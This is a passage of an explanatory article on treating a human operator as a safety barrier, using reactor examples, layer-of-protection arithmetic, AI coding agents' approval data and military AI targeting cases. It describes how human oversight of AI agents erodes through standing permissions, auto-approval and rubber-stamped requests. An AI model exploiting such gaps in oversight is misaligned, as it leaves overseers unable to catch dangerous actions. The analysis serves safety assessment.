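# The human operator as the last safety barrier: how to assess the role when recommendation systems gain autonomy

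## What a safety barrier is, and how a person becomes the last one

A safety barrier is anything that can stop a hazardous sequence of events or limit the harm it does. It may be a device such as a relief valve, a structure such as a blast wall, or an action a person takes. Chemical plants, drilling rigs, aircraft and hospitals rely on several barriers, and usually at least one of them is human. For example, an operator answers an alarm, a pilot queries an instruction, or a surgical team checks which knee it is about to operate on. *Human Factors in Barrier Thinking* (2015), a conference paper on process safety, describes human performance as the barrier that industries with major-accident hazards rely on most widely.

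A recommendation system is software that proposes an action on a physical system, whether or not it can also carry the action out. The human operator now also has to notice and refuse dangerous proposals. A safety engineer must decide whether the operator counts as a barrier at all and, if so, how often that barrier will fail. Both answers can change as the software moves from advising to acting.

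### A reactor that can overheat

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the feed comes in too fast, the reaction produces heat faster than the water can remove it. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. Chemical engineers call this a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

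Software monitors the reactor and recommends changes to the feed rate. It makes 20 recommendations per 12-hour shift, or 14,600 a year. On average, one recommendation a year is dangerous, meaning that following it would send the reactor towards a runaway. The feed valve does not move until an operator in the control room approves the recommendation.

Two more barriers back up the operator. An automatic temperature trip cuts off the feed when the reactor gets too hot, and a relief system vents the vessel before the pressure bursts it. Each fails one in every hundred times it is needed. The company tolerates at most one runaway reaction in 100,000 years, counting only those that the relief system also fails to handle.

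### Drawing the barriers: the bow-tie

Engineers often lay out such a case as a bow-tie diagram. It starts from a hazard, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *How does bowtie work* defines as something in or around an activity that has the potential to cause harm. In the example, the hazard is the reacting mixture, which is present every day and does no damage while under control. The knot of the bow-tie is the "top event", the moment when control is lost, which here is when the temperature leaves its safe range. Possible causes fan out to the left of the knot and possible consequences to the right.

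The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and Britain's Energy Institute (EI) describe the rest of the drawing in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*. Prevention barriers sit on the left, between a cause and the top event, and mitigation barriers sit on the right and reduce the harm after control is lost. The operator and the trip therefore belong on the left and the relief system on the right. The analyst can add the factors that weaken each barrier beneath it, such as fatigue or skipped maintenance.

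The cause on the far left is the initiating event, the failure or error that starts the sequence, counted per year. In the example it is the dangerous recommendation, at one per year. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), which summarises the position of the British professional body for ergonomics, advises against drawing the operator's mistake there. An analyst who draws human error as a cause starts inventing barriers against the error and overlooks the barriers that the error can defeat. When an operator approves a dangerous recommendation, a barrier has failed to stop a sequence that had already started.

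### Layers with holes

No barrier works every time. The best-known illustration of this is in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which compares a system's defences, including alarms, automatic shutdowns and control room operators, to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters, because an accident requires the holes in many slices to line up for a moment.

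Reason traced the holes in safety barriers to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, such as understaffing, an untrustworthy indicator or a procedure nobody can follow, and can lie dormant for years. Latent conditions are more useful for assessing a human barrier because an engineer can find and remove them before anything happens, whereas it is hard to foresee which slip an operator will make on a given night.

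The model grew out of nuclear engineering as much as psychology. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts how the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987 and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested the cheese. The paper also reviews criticism that the model is too simple and too general, and concludes that it remains relevant. For assessing an operator's role, the model is limited because it gives no numbers and suggests that the holes in one slice are unrelated to those in the next. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that this second assumption may be false. In an emergency, haste can open a hole in every check at once. The surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a technician may mislabel the X-ray, and nobody may have marked the site of the operation.

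### Putting numbers on the layers

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s. Before then, according to CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won arguments over how many layers a process needed. In LOPA, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by each barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the barrier fails when needed. The result is how often the sequence of events gets past every barrier. If this exceeds the tolerable frequency, the analyst looks for another barrier or a better one.

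For the reactor the sum is:

runaways per year = dangerous recommendations per year × PFD of operator × PFD of trip × PFD of relief system

Without the operator, one dangerous recommendation a year, multiplied by 0.01 for the trip and 0.01 for the relief system, gives 0.0001 runaways a year, or one in 10,000 years. That is ten times the tolerable frequency. If the operator is to provide the remaining tenfold reduction, the operator's PFD must be 0.1 or lower. LOPA practitioners call the risk reduction that an analysis claims for a barrier its credit, so the plant needs a credit of ten for the operator.

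The operator's PFD here is the miss probability, the chance that the operator lets a recommendation through, given that it is dangerous. The other 14,599 decisions in the year are not part of this calculation, although they considerably affect the operator's state of mind when the dangerous one arrives.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. At 0.1, the example would pass with no margin. But these are general figures for operators acting on demand, and they may not apply to a person who approves recommendations all day.

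Even for hardware, reliability figures on paper deserve suspicion. Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, cite the blowout preventer, the assembly of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency. A Norwegian industry guideline required a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0.001 and 0.01. In 11 cases in which crews on deep-water rigs pressed the activation button, the device brought the well under control six times, a failure rate of 45 per cent. The sample is small and the conditions were no doubt bad, but a blowout preventer has to work in such conditions.

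### Why the layers must fail independently

The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event, as *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from the consultancy Primatech, states. The chance that the operator and the trip both fail is the chance that the operator fails times the chance that the trip fails given that the operator has failed. An analyst may therefore use 0.01 for the trip only if the operator's failure makes the trip's failure no more likely.

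Suppose one temperature probe supplies the software, the operator's screen and the trip, and one in ten dangerous recommendations occurs because the probe reads low. In those cases, the software recommends more feed because the reactor appears cool. The operator sees the same low reading on the screen and approves. The trip doesn't fire because its reading never reaches the limit, so only the relief system is left.

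| Cause of the dangerous recommendation | Times per year | Operator | Trip | Relief | Runaways per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared probe reads low | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Anything else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000009 |
| Total | 1 | | | | about 0.001 |

The total is about a hundred times the tolerable frequency, and almost all of it comes from the one cause in ten that disables two barriers together. Halving the operator's miss probability in the remaining cases would barely change the total. A separate probe for the trip would cut the faulty-probe cases to 0.00001 runaways a year and the total to about 0.00002. That is still about twice the tolerable frequency, because the operator would still see the false reading. Engineers use the term "dependence" for the degree to which one failure makes another more likely.

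*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses the overfilling of a petrol storage tank, modelled on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. One barrier is a high-level alarm with a control room operator who responds to it. If the overfill starts because staff have lined up the wrong tank, the alarm and operator together get a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If it starts because the tank gauge sticks or reads low, they get no credit (a PFD of 1), because the alarm takes its signal from that same gauge. The operator is equally competent in both cases, so a PFD describes a person facing a particular initiating event with particular information, rather than the person alone.

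Chambers also shows why considering one initiating event is rarely enough. The tank has five, and their results have to be added. The worst one alone would require one further barrier with a PFD of about 0.017, while all five together require about 0.0046, which is nearly four times as strict. A full study of the reactor would likewise add cooling failures, stuck valves and other initiating events to the dangerous recommendations.

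The independence condition is harder for a person to meet than for a device. The same operator often both runs the process and serves as the check on it. In slides for HSE, Chambers (2016) described the independence of operators and their tasks as problematic to implement and demonstrate.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

An active barrier, unlike a passive one such as a wall, must detect that something is wrong, decide what to do, and act. In the temperature trip, a sensor, a logic unit and a valve each perform one of these steps. In a human barrier, one person may perform all three, and the barrier fails if any step fails.

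Suppose the operator notices 95 per cent of dangerous recommendations, draws the right conclusion about 96 per cent of those, and then carries out the right action in 99 per cent of those cases. The chance of getting through all three steps is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.90. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore close to 0.1, even though each step succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

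The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) reports that most failures occur in detection and diagnosis, and that an operator who knows what to do but turns the wrong valve is much less common. Yang and Haugen describe a failure of each of the two main kinds. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, habit had weakened detection. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and staff had got used to ignoring most of them. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the crew read the instrument but made the wrong diagnosis. They took zero pressure in one pipe as proof that the well was sealed, but the pipe was not connected to the space below, so its pressure could not show whether the well was sealed.

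How hard each step is depends on the task. McLeod and Randle reproduce a performance standard for a crane driver who hears an overload alarm. The driver must understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three, and stopping should require no judgement. The reactor operator, by contrast, only has to withhold agreement to keep the valve where it is. But no alarm marks the dangerous recommendation, which looks like the other 14,599, so the operator has to find it by judgement alone.

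### How the last place falls to a person

The last barrier is the one after which nothing else prevents the physical consequence. Whether the reactor operator is the last barrier depends on the consequence. The operator is the last barrier against a wrong feed rate, because the valve moves once the operator agrees, but only the first of three against a runaway, before the trip and the relief line. If a maintenance crew has bypassed the trip and a deposit has blocked the relief line, the operator becomes the last barrier against the runaway too, without anyone having decided it, and may not know it. AHRQ similarly observes that weaknesses in hospital defenses coincide so often that a single defense may be all that protects a patient from harm. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl themselves switched off one safety system after another.

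More often, somebody makes a person the last barrier on purpose, and for good reasons. A trip acts on its reading even when the reading is wrong. If a failed sensor shows an impossible temperature, the trip shuts the plant down, but an operator can compare the neighbouring instruments, recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running. People can also respond to situations that the designers did not foresee, and Yang and Haugen point out that no designer can foresee everything. The human capacity to compensate and adapt is, according to Reason, among a system's most important safeguards.

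Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, argues that human action remains the final and most important barrier even in highly automated operations. Hoem also points out that nobody has data on the incidents crews avert today, because averting them passes for normal work. Accident statistics therefore record the failures but not the rescues, which makes people look less reliable than they are. The missing data also means that an engineer who wants to claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for the operator cannot use those rescues as evidence.

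A person can also become the last barrier for a less respectable reason, which is that it saves money. The operator is already in the room, so when the calculated risk comes out ten times too high, adding an approval step costs far less than adding an automatic trip. Yang and Haugen note that companies often choose a new procedure because it is quick and inexpensive.

People are made the last barrier because they are flexible, but that flexibility also makes them less predictable than a valve. An operator under pressure to keep production going may delay a shutdown, and Yang and Haugen found several accident reports in which last barriers were activated too late. Operators can develop two further weaknesses when they work with software that is nearly always right. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. Automation bias is following wrong automated advice,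 or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Both raise the miss probability, and the reactor operator could easily develop them because only one dangerous recommendation a year appears among thousands of sound ones.

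## Describing what the operator does at each level of autonomy

A safety engineer should describe the operator's role in detail before judging whether it is a barrier. The common description, "the operator supervises the system", is too vague because it covers both an operator who must press a button before a reactor's feed valve moves and one who reads in the morning what the software did overnight. Only the first operator can stop a dangerous recommendation from being carried out.

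### Six questions about the role

Six questions cover most of what the engineer needs. The table gives the answers for the reactor as it runs today, under approval, where nothing happens until a person agrees. Its last column gives the answers for a veto window, where the software acts after a set time, assumed here to be ten minutes, unless a person objects.

| Question | Approval | Veto window |
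|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the change? | The software | The software |
| Who decides? | The operator | The software, unless the operator objects |
| Who moves the valve? | The software, once the operator agrees | The software, once the window closes |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The valve stays where it is | The valve moves |
| How long does the person have? | The software sets no limit | Ten minutes |
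| How many decisions arrive? | 20 per shift, or 1.7 an hour | 20 per shift, or 1.7 an hour |

Assessors should base their description of the operator's work on what they observe in the control room, not on the operating manual. The manual describes what the designers intended when the plant installed the software. An assessor who spends a night beside the operator may find something different, such as one person responsible for two reactors.

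The engineer has to assess the time available carefully, because the chemistry can set a limit even where the software does not. If the reactor is already warming and the software recommends less feed, the feed stays too high if nobody responds. The engineer therefore has to write down what happens when the operator doesn't respond to each kind of recommendation. For the one dangerous recommendation a year in the example, not responding is safe when the software needs approval to act, because the harm comes from following the recommendation.

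### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The table paraphrases the later version and adds what happens if the person does nothing.

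| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | **Action** |
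| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Action |

The reactor is at level 5. The steps between levels differ greatly in how they affect the operator's role as a safety barrier. Moving from level 4 to level 5 saves the operator from entering the new feed rate by hand. At level 6, the system would change the feed rate if the operator didn't respond, whereas level 5 treats no response as a refusal.

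A single number also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. At the reactor, instruments acquire nearly all the information, and the software does most of the analysis by predicting the temperature that a new feed rate will produce. The operator has the final say only over the decision. An engineer who recorded only "level 5" would overlook how much the operator depends on the instruments and software before making that decision. If a shared temperature probe reads low, the operator still has full authority over the decision but no good information to base it on.

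Recent work on AI has produced shorter scales. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for software security and five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should have. These are how serious its consequences are, how reversible it is, how quickly it must happen, how easily somebody can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. The criteria also apply well to a chemical plant. A feed increase can have severe consequences, and the operator may be unable to reverse them once the reaction starts speeding itself up, whereas a feed decrease mostly just reduces production. The two actions could reasonably have different levels of autonomy, even though the same software proposes both.

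*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that scales of this kind describe how a person's role shifts as autonomy grows, but not the mental work that each shift demands. To approve an action properly, a person has to assess it as an expert, anticipate side effects, and remember what the system has already done and what it is trying to achieve. A level number doesn't show whether anyone can do this as fast as requests arrive, so the questions about time and number belong in the description.

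### When silence lets the action through

Under approval, a dangerous recommendation reaches the valve only if the operator agrees to it. An operator who is asleep, on the telephone or dealing with a leak elsewhere blocks it without knowing. Under a veto window, the recommendation goes through unless the operator notices it, recognises the danger and objects within ten minutes, so an operator who is asleep or busy lets it through.

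Absence alone can use up the operator's credit. If the operator is away from the screen or fully occupied during one veto window in ten, the miss probability is at least 0.1, the maximum allowed for the reactor, even without any errors of judgement. The true figure is probably worse than the average absence suggests, because a plant disturbance can produce a dangerous recommendation and also set off the alarms that keep the operator busy.

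The level of autonomy also affects how soon people notice an equipment fault. If the operator's screen freezes under approval, recommendations pile up, the feed rate stops changing and somebody soon complains. If it freezes under a veto window, the software keeps applying its recommendations and production looks normal, so the plant may run for days without a human check before anyone finds out.

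A veto window can still be a reasonable choice. Nearly all the recommendations for the reactor are sound, and waiting for the operator to approve each one slightly reduces production. When delay is dangerous, as with a recommendation to cut the feed to a warming reactor, it may be safer to act unless the operator objects. An engineer can defend a veto window for a particular kind of recommendation, but should not apply to it a failure probability estimated for cases where the operator must approve.

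### The time budget

A person can check only as many recommendations as there is time for. The calculation is short:

share of shift spent checking = recommendations per shift × minutes per check ÷ minutes in the shift

In a real check, the operator compares neighbouring instruments, looks at the recent temperature trend and considers what the new feed rate would do. If each check takes five minutes, checking 20 recommendations in a 12-hour shift takes 100 minutes, or 14 per cent of the operator's time, which is substantial but feasible.

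If the company extends the software to more of the plant and it makes 200 recommendations a shift, checking them all would take 1,000 minutes, or 139 per cent of the shift. An operator with no other duties could check 144. One who can spare three hours from running the plant could check 36, and would approve the other 164 without fully checking them. Spreading the three hours evenly would allow 54 seconds for each recommendation, which may be enough to spot a misplaced decimal point but not to compare instruments.

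This result does not depend on the operator's skill or conscientiousness, so neither training nor a procedure requiring the operator to check everything can fix it. An operator given such a procedure has to break it to keep the plant running.

Averaging over a shift also makes the time budget look better than it is, because recommendations tend to arrive in clusters when conditions change. Suppose five arrive together, each with a ten-minute veto window. The operator checks two of them properly, and the software carries out the other three before the operator gets to them. Checking may still take up only 14 per cent of the operator's time over the whole shift. The engineer should therefore calculate the budget for the busiest hour as well as for the shift.

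### How autonomy grows without anyone deciding it

Most increases in autonomy are less conspicuous than moving a reactor from approval to a veto window, a change that a company would presumably discuss first. They are introduced as conveniences, often at the request of operators who are tired of clicking.

Software can group recommendations for convenience, but the engineer still has to count each change to the plant. If 200 recommendations are presented in bundles of ten, the operator has only 20 decisions to make, but each bundle takes 50 minutes to check. Counting only the decisions would make the time budget appear to fall back to 14 per cent.

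A standing permission lets the system make some changes without asking the operator each time. An operator who has approved a hundred small feed changes may tick a box that allows every change of up to 2 per cent. Each change is harmless alone, but ten increases of 2 per cent in a row raise the feed by 22 per cent, a total no one has approved. The plant may later widen the limit to 5 per cent because nothing went wrong at 2 per cent. For every change inside the limit, the reactor has moved from level 5 to level 7 or beyond, while the safety documents still describe a person who approves each recommendation.

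Programming tools offer the same conveniences. Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, running commands on a computer as it goes. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so such a command can do almost anything.

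A supplier can also change the level of autonomy by changing a default. Claude Code, a similar agent made by Anthropic, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans started with an automated check in place of the user's approval. Anthropic announced the change and let users switch back. A plant that buys its recommendation software should still read the release notes for such changes, since an update can alter the operator's role without anyone on site changing a setting.

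The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable the system is. In a hazardous plant, approval limits, bundle sizes and standing permissions should therefore be under the same change control as the trip settings, with a name and a reason recorded for each change.

### How often users of AI agents approve, and how often they stop being asked

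Developers of AI agents can count every approval, which few control rooms do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because careful and careless people both approve nearly everything when nearly all requests are harmless. If only one of 14,600 recommendations were wrong, a perfect reactor operator would still approve more than 99.99 per cent of them.

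Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so people do push back when they see a whole plan. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they had in mind, so the gap between 3 and 39 per cent does not measure only attention to danger.

An experiment in the same publication gives more direct evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check that Anthropic was testing blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

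These numbers need some discounting because the testers were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval. A trained operator beside a real reactor should catch more than 13.6 per cent, but a miss probability of 0.1 requires catching 90 per cent. The decline over a session also suggests that operators may miss more if a plant goes from 20 recommendations a shift to 200.

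Many users no longer see the requests at all. Anthropic counted the following among Claude Code users in 2026:

| Setting or habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule allowing some commands | 49.5% of users |
| Users who had switched off approval, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, at least once | 62% of users |
| Interactive sessions that started with approval switched off | 25% of sessions |

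Nearly all the standing rules were broad. About 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command outright, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These figures are counts of settings, so they depend much less on Anthropic's test design than the experiment's results do.

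Operators also seem to grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

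That reading is plausible for programming, but few interruptions were obviously about danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works best where somebody can undo the last step. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled from its public programming interface were irreversible. At the reactor, the operator may be unable to undo the action that matters most, so watching and interrupting would be a much poorer substitute for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

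### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) recounts that the operators acted on the system's automated classification of the aircraft as threats.

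Of the four stages, analysis was where automation mattered most. The system classified the target, and the crew based its decision mainly on that classification. According to Stein, missile-defence decisions are made in fractions of a minute, which would rule out a five-minute check of the kind assumed for the reactor. Even a brief independent check would take time needed to respond to an incoming missile. A role description that recorded only "the crew decides" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the crew's reliance on a classification it had little time to check.

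A later analysis, which Stein summarises, identified unwarranted trust in the classification as a primary contributing factor. It attributed that trust to training that put too little emphasis on verifying the classification independently, and to how the military had developed the system and the culture around it. Stein calls the resulting oversight nominal rather than substantive. The two incidents show that skilled people can have formal authority over a decision but little practical means of contradicting the machine. They are too few to give a failure rate, and Stein does not report how often crews rejected a wrong classification.

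### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, supports military targeting at a much larger scale. In Iran in 2026, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

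Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said AI tools helped pick targets and humans approved the strike. People kept the decision, at least formally, so this is level 5 at most on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Albergotti puts the deaths at more than 150. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the television station KEYT. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed the site as military.

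Journalists have published several accounts of the cause, mostly from anonymous officials. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike and probably to an error in the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the compound had been on a list that the military compiled over decades, and that reviewers rechecked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. Reviewers who notice an anomaly would normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether these reviewers did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have turned up the school.

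Reports from July emphasize haste more. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The software used to develop targets had displayed such warnings. If this is right, the officials were prompted to check the intelligence and overrode the prompt.

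*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials named outdated intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role by mentioning no other cause. One analyst had reportedly noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault.

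None of this is an official finding. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, received the investigators' findings in April, according to KEYT. As of early July, the Pentagon had neither formally released them nor given a final account (Associated Press, 2026). Members of Congress demanded their publication later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, according to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it.

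The accounts agree that the information about the site was out of date, but differ on why human review failed to correct it, including whether reliance on Maven played a part. Cooper's statement that humans approved the strike is consistent with all of the accounts, so it cannot settle the question. A reviewer who compares a proposed target with its source record will find that the two match, even if that record is out of date.

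The time available helps narrow down what the operators could have done. According to Erfan, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 83 hours of work, which four people working around the clock could manage. A five-minute check would have confirmed that the database listed a military site, but finding the school required comparing images from different years or searching public sources. At an hour per target, that would take at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 people working around the clock. Some of this work could have been done years earlier, since the site had long been on the list. But the Central Command team responsible for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

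Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, some of the people approving targets were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. An engineer describing the reactor operator's role can look for the same gap by listing each instrument reading that supports a recommendation and who is responsible for noticing if it is wrong.

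## Testing whether the operator qualifies as a barrier

LOPA counts a barrier only if it is an independent protection layer (IPL), which means that it works independently of the other barriers, is effective and can be audited. The same rules apply to a person as to a valve. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) restates the CCPS criteria for a human barrier. The barrier must be independent of the others and able to prevent the consequence, and the site must practise it, test it and audit the tests.

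British guidance sets much the same conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written jointly by regulators and companies after the Buncefield explosion, requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. It treats timeliness as part of effectiveness, but timeliness should be tested separately because people respond slowly. An operator who fails any of these tests gets no credit as a barrier.

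IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, limits the combined credit for an alarm and the operator's response to ten if the alarm reaches the operator through the plant's ordinary control system. The reactor needs a credit of exactly ten from its operator.

### Effectiveness: detecting the danger and reaching a safe state

The fuel-storage guidance treats a layer that lacks any of the three steps of detecting, deciding and acting as an improvement to another barrier rather than a barrier in its own right. For a layer that relies on an alarm, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists four parts: a sensor, a light or horn, the operator's response, and the equipment the operator uses to act.

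HSE, drawing on an industry guide to alarm systems, expects a safety alarm to stand out from other alarms and to have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. A dangerous recommendation comes with no signal to distinguish it from the others, and an instruction to "review each recommendation carefully" falls far short of the written response HSE expects.

An operator who has a written limit to check against comes much closer to qualifying as a barrier. For example, the plant's chemists could draw up a table of the highest feed rate allowed at each reactor temperature. The operator would then read the temperature, look up the limit and refuse any recommended feed rate above it.

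But the table reveals only the errors it covers. If a supplier delivers a more concentrated feed, the same flow produces more heat, so a recommendation within the limit may still be dangerous. The engineer should list the ways a dangerous recommendation can arise and claim credit for the operator only in the cases the operator has some means of detecting.

Refusing a recommendation must also leave the reactor in a safe state. If the software recommends too large an increase in feed, refusing keeps the feed at a rate the reactor was already handling. But if the reactor is warming and needs a 20 per cent cut in feed, and the software recommends only 5 per cent, an operator who refuses leaves the feed higher than if they had accepted. The safe response is to stop the feed by hand, so the operator needs a manual control and an instruction on when to use it. The control should not run through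 the recommendation software, because a single fault could then cause the bad recommendation and disable the control.

### Independence: evidence that the software did not supply

The fuel-storage guidance discusses a similar problem, in which one person opens a valve and a second person checks it. If both take the valve's number from the same wrong document, the check won't catch the mistake. The analyst therefore has to explain why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed and, for the reactor, why the operator would spot an error in the software's recommendation.

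The guidance grades checkers by their dependence on the person they check. The right-hand column applies the grades to the reactor.

| Dependence | The checker | The reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Has no reason to find an error that the first person missed | Sees only the software's temperature reading and forecast |
| High | Can work out the right action alone, but shares a link with the first person | Calculates a feed rate by hand from the software's temperature reading |
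| Moderate | Has a weak link to the first person | Has a separate temperature reading but no written limit |
| Low | Is sufficiently independent, and the check is designed to reveal errors | Has a separate temperature reading and a written limit |

Some dependence between a check and the work being checked is hard to see on paper. A checker may correctly confirm that a valve is closed but be looking at the wrong valve because the first person pointed it out. An operator who looks only at the trend chart attached to a recommendation has the same problem. The guidance also warns that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work. The team that maintains the recommendation software could likewise tolerate errors because an operator approves every recommendation.

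### Counting the approval only once

The operator's approval can enter the calculation either as a barrier or as part of the initiating event's frequency. So far the initiating event has been the dangerous recommendation, which occurs once a year, and the operator has been a barrier against it. An analyst could instead start from the dangerous feed change, which happens only if the operator agrees. Its frequency is 1 × 0.1, or 0.1 a year, and the operator no longer counts as a barrier. Both versions give 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one runaway in 100,000 years.

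An analyst who starts from 0.1 dangerous feed changes a year and then multiplies by the operator's 0.1 probability of failure again counts the operator twice. The resulting estimate, one runaway in a million years, is a tenth of the correct frequency.

The operator's approval is arguably part of the initiating event. The fuel-storage guidance treats people who carry out normal control as part of the ordinary control system, and approving 20 feed changes a shift looks like normal control. HSE likewise excludes from its guidance on alarm response any task whose failure would itself start the accident. If the approval is part of the initiating event, an analyst may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, unless the whole control system meets IEC 61511. The software and the operator together produce 0.1 a year, just above this minimum. The plant therefore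 could not claim a miss probability much below 0.09, even with an excellent operator.

Wherever the analysis places the approval, it cannot credit the same person again later in the sequence. If the operator approves a dangerous increase and a high-temperature alarm then sounds, the operator's response to that alarm doesn't count. Bridges and colleagues explain that whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present. The approval also doesn't count if the operator caused the bad recommendation. An operator who typed the wrong feed concentration into the software at the start of the shift is unlikely to question the resulting feed rate.

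### Process safety time and the time a person may use

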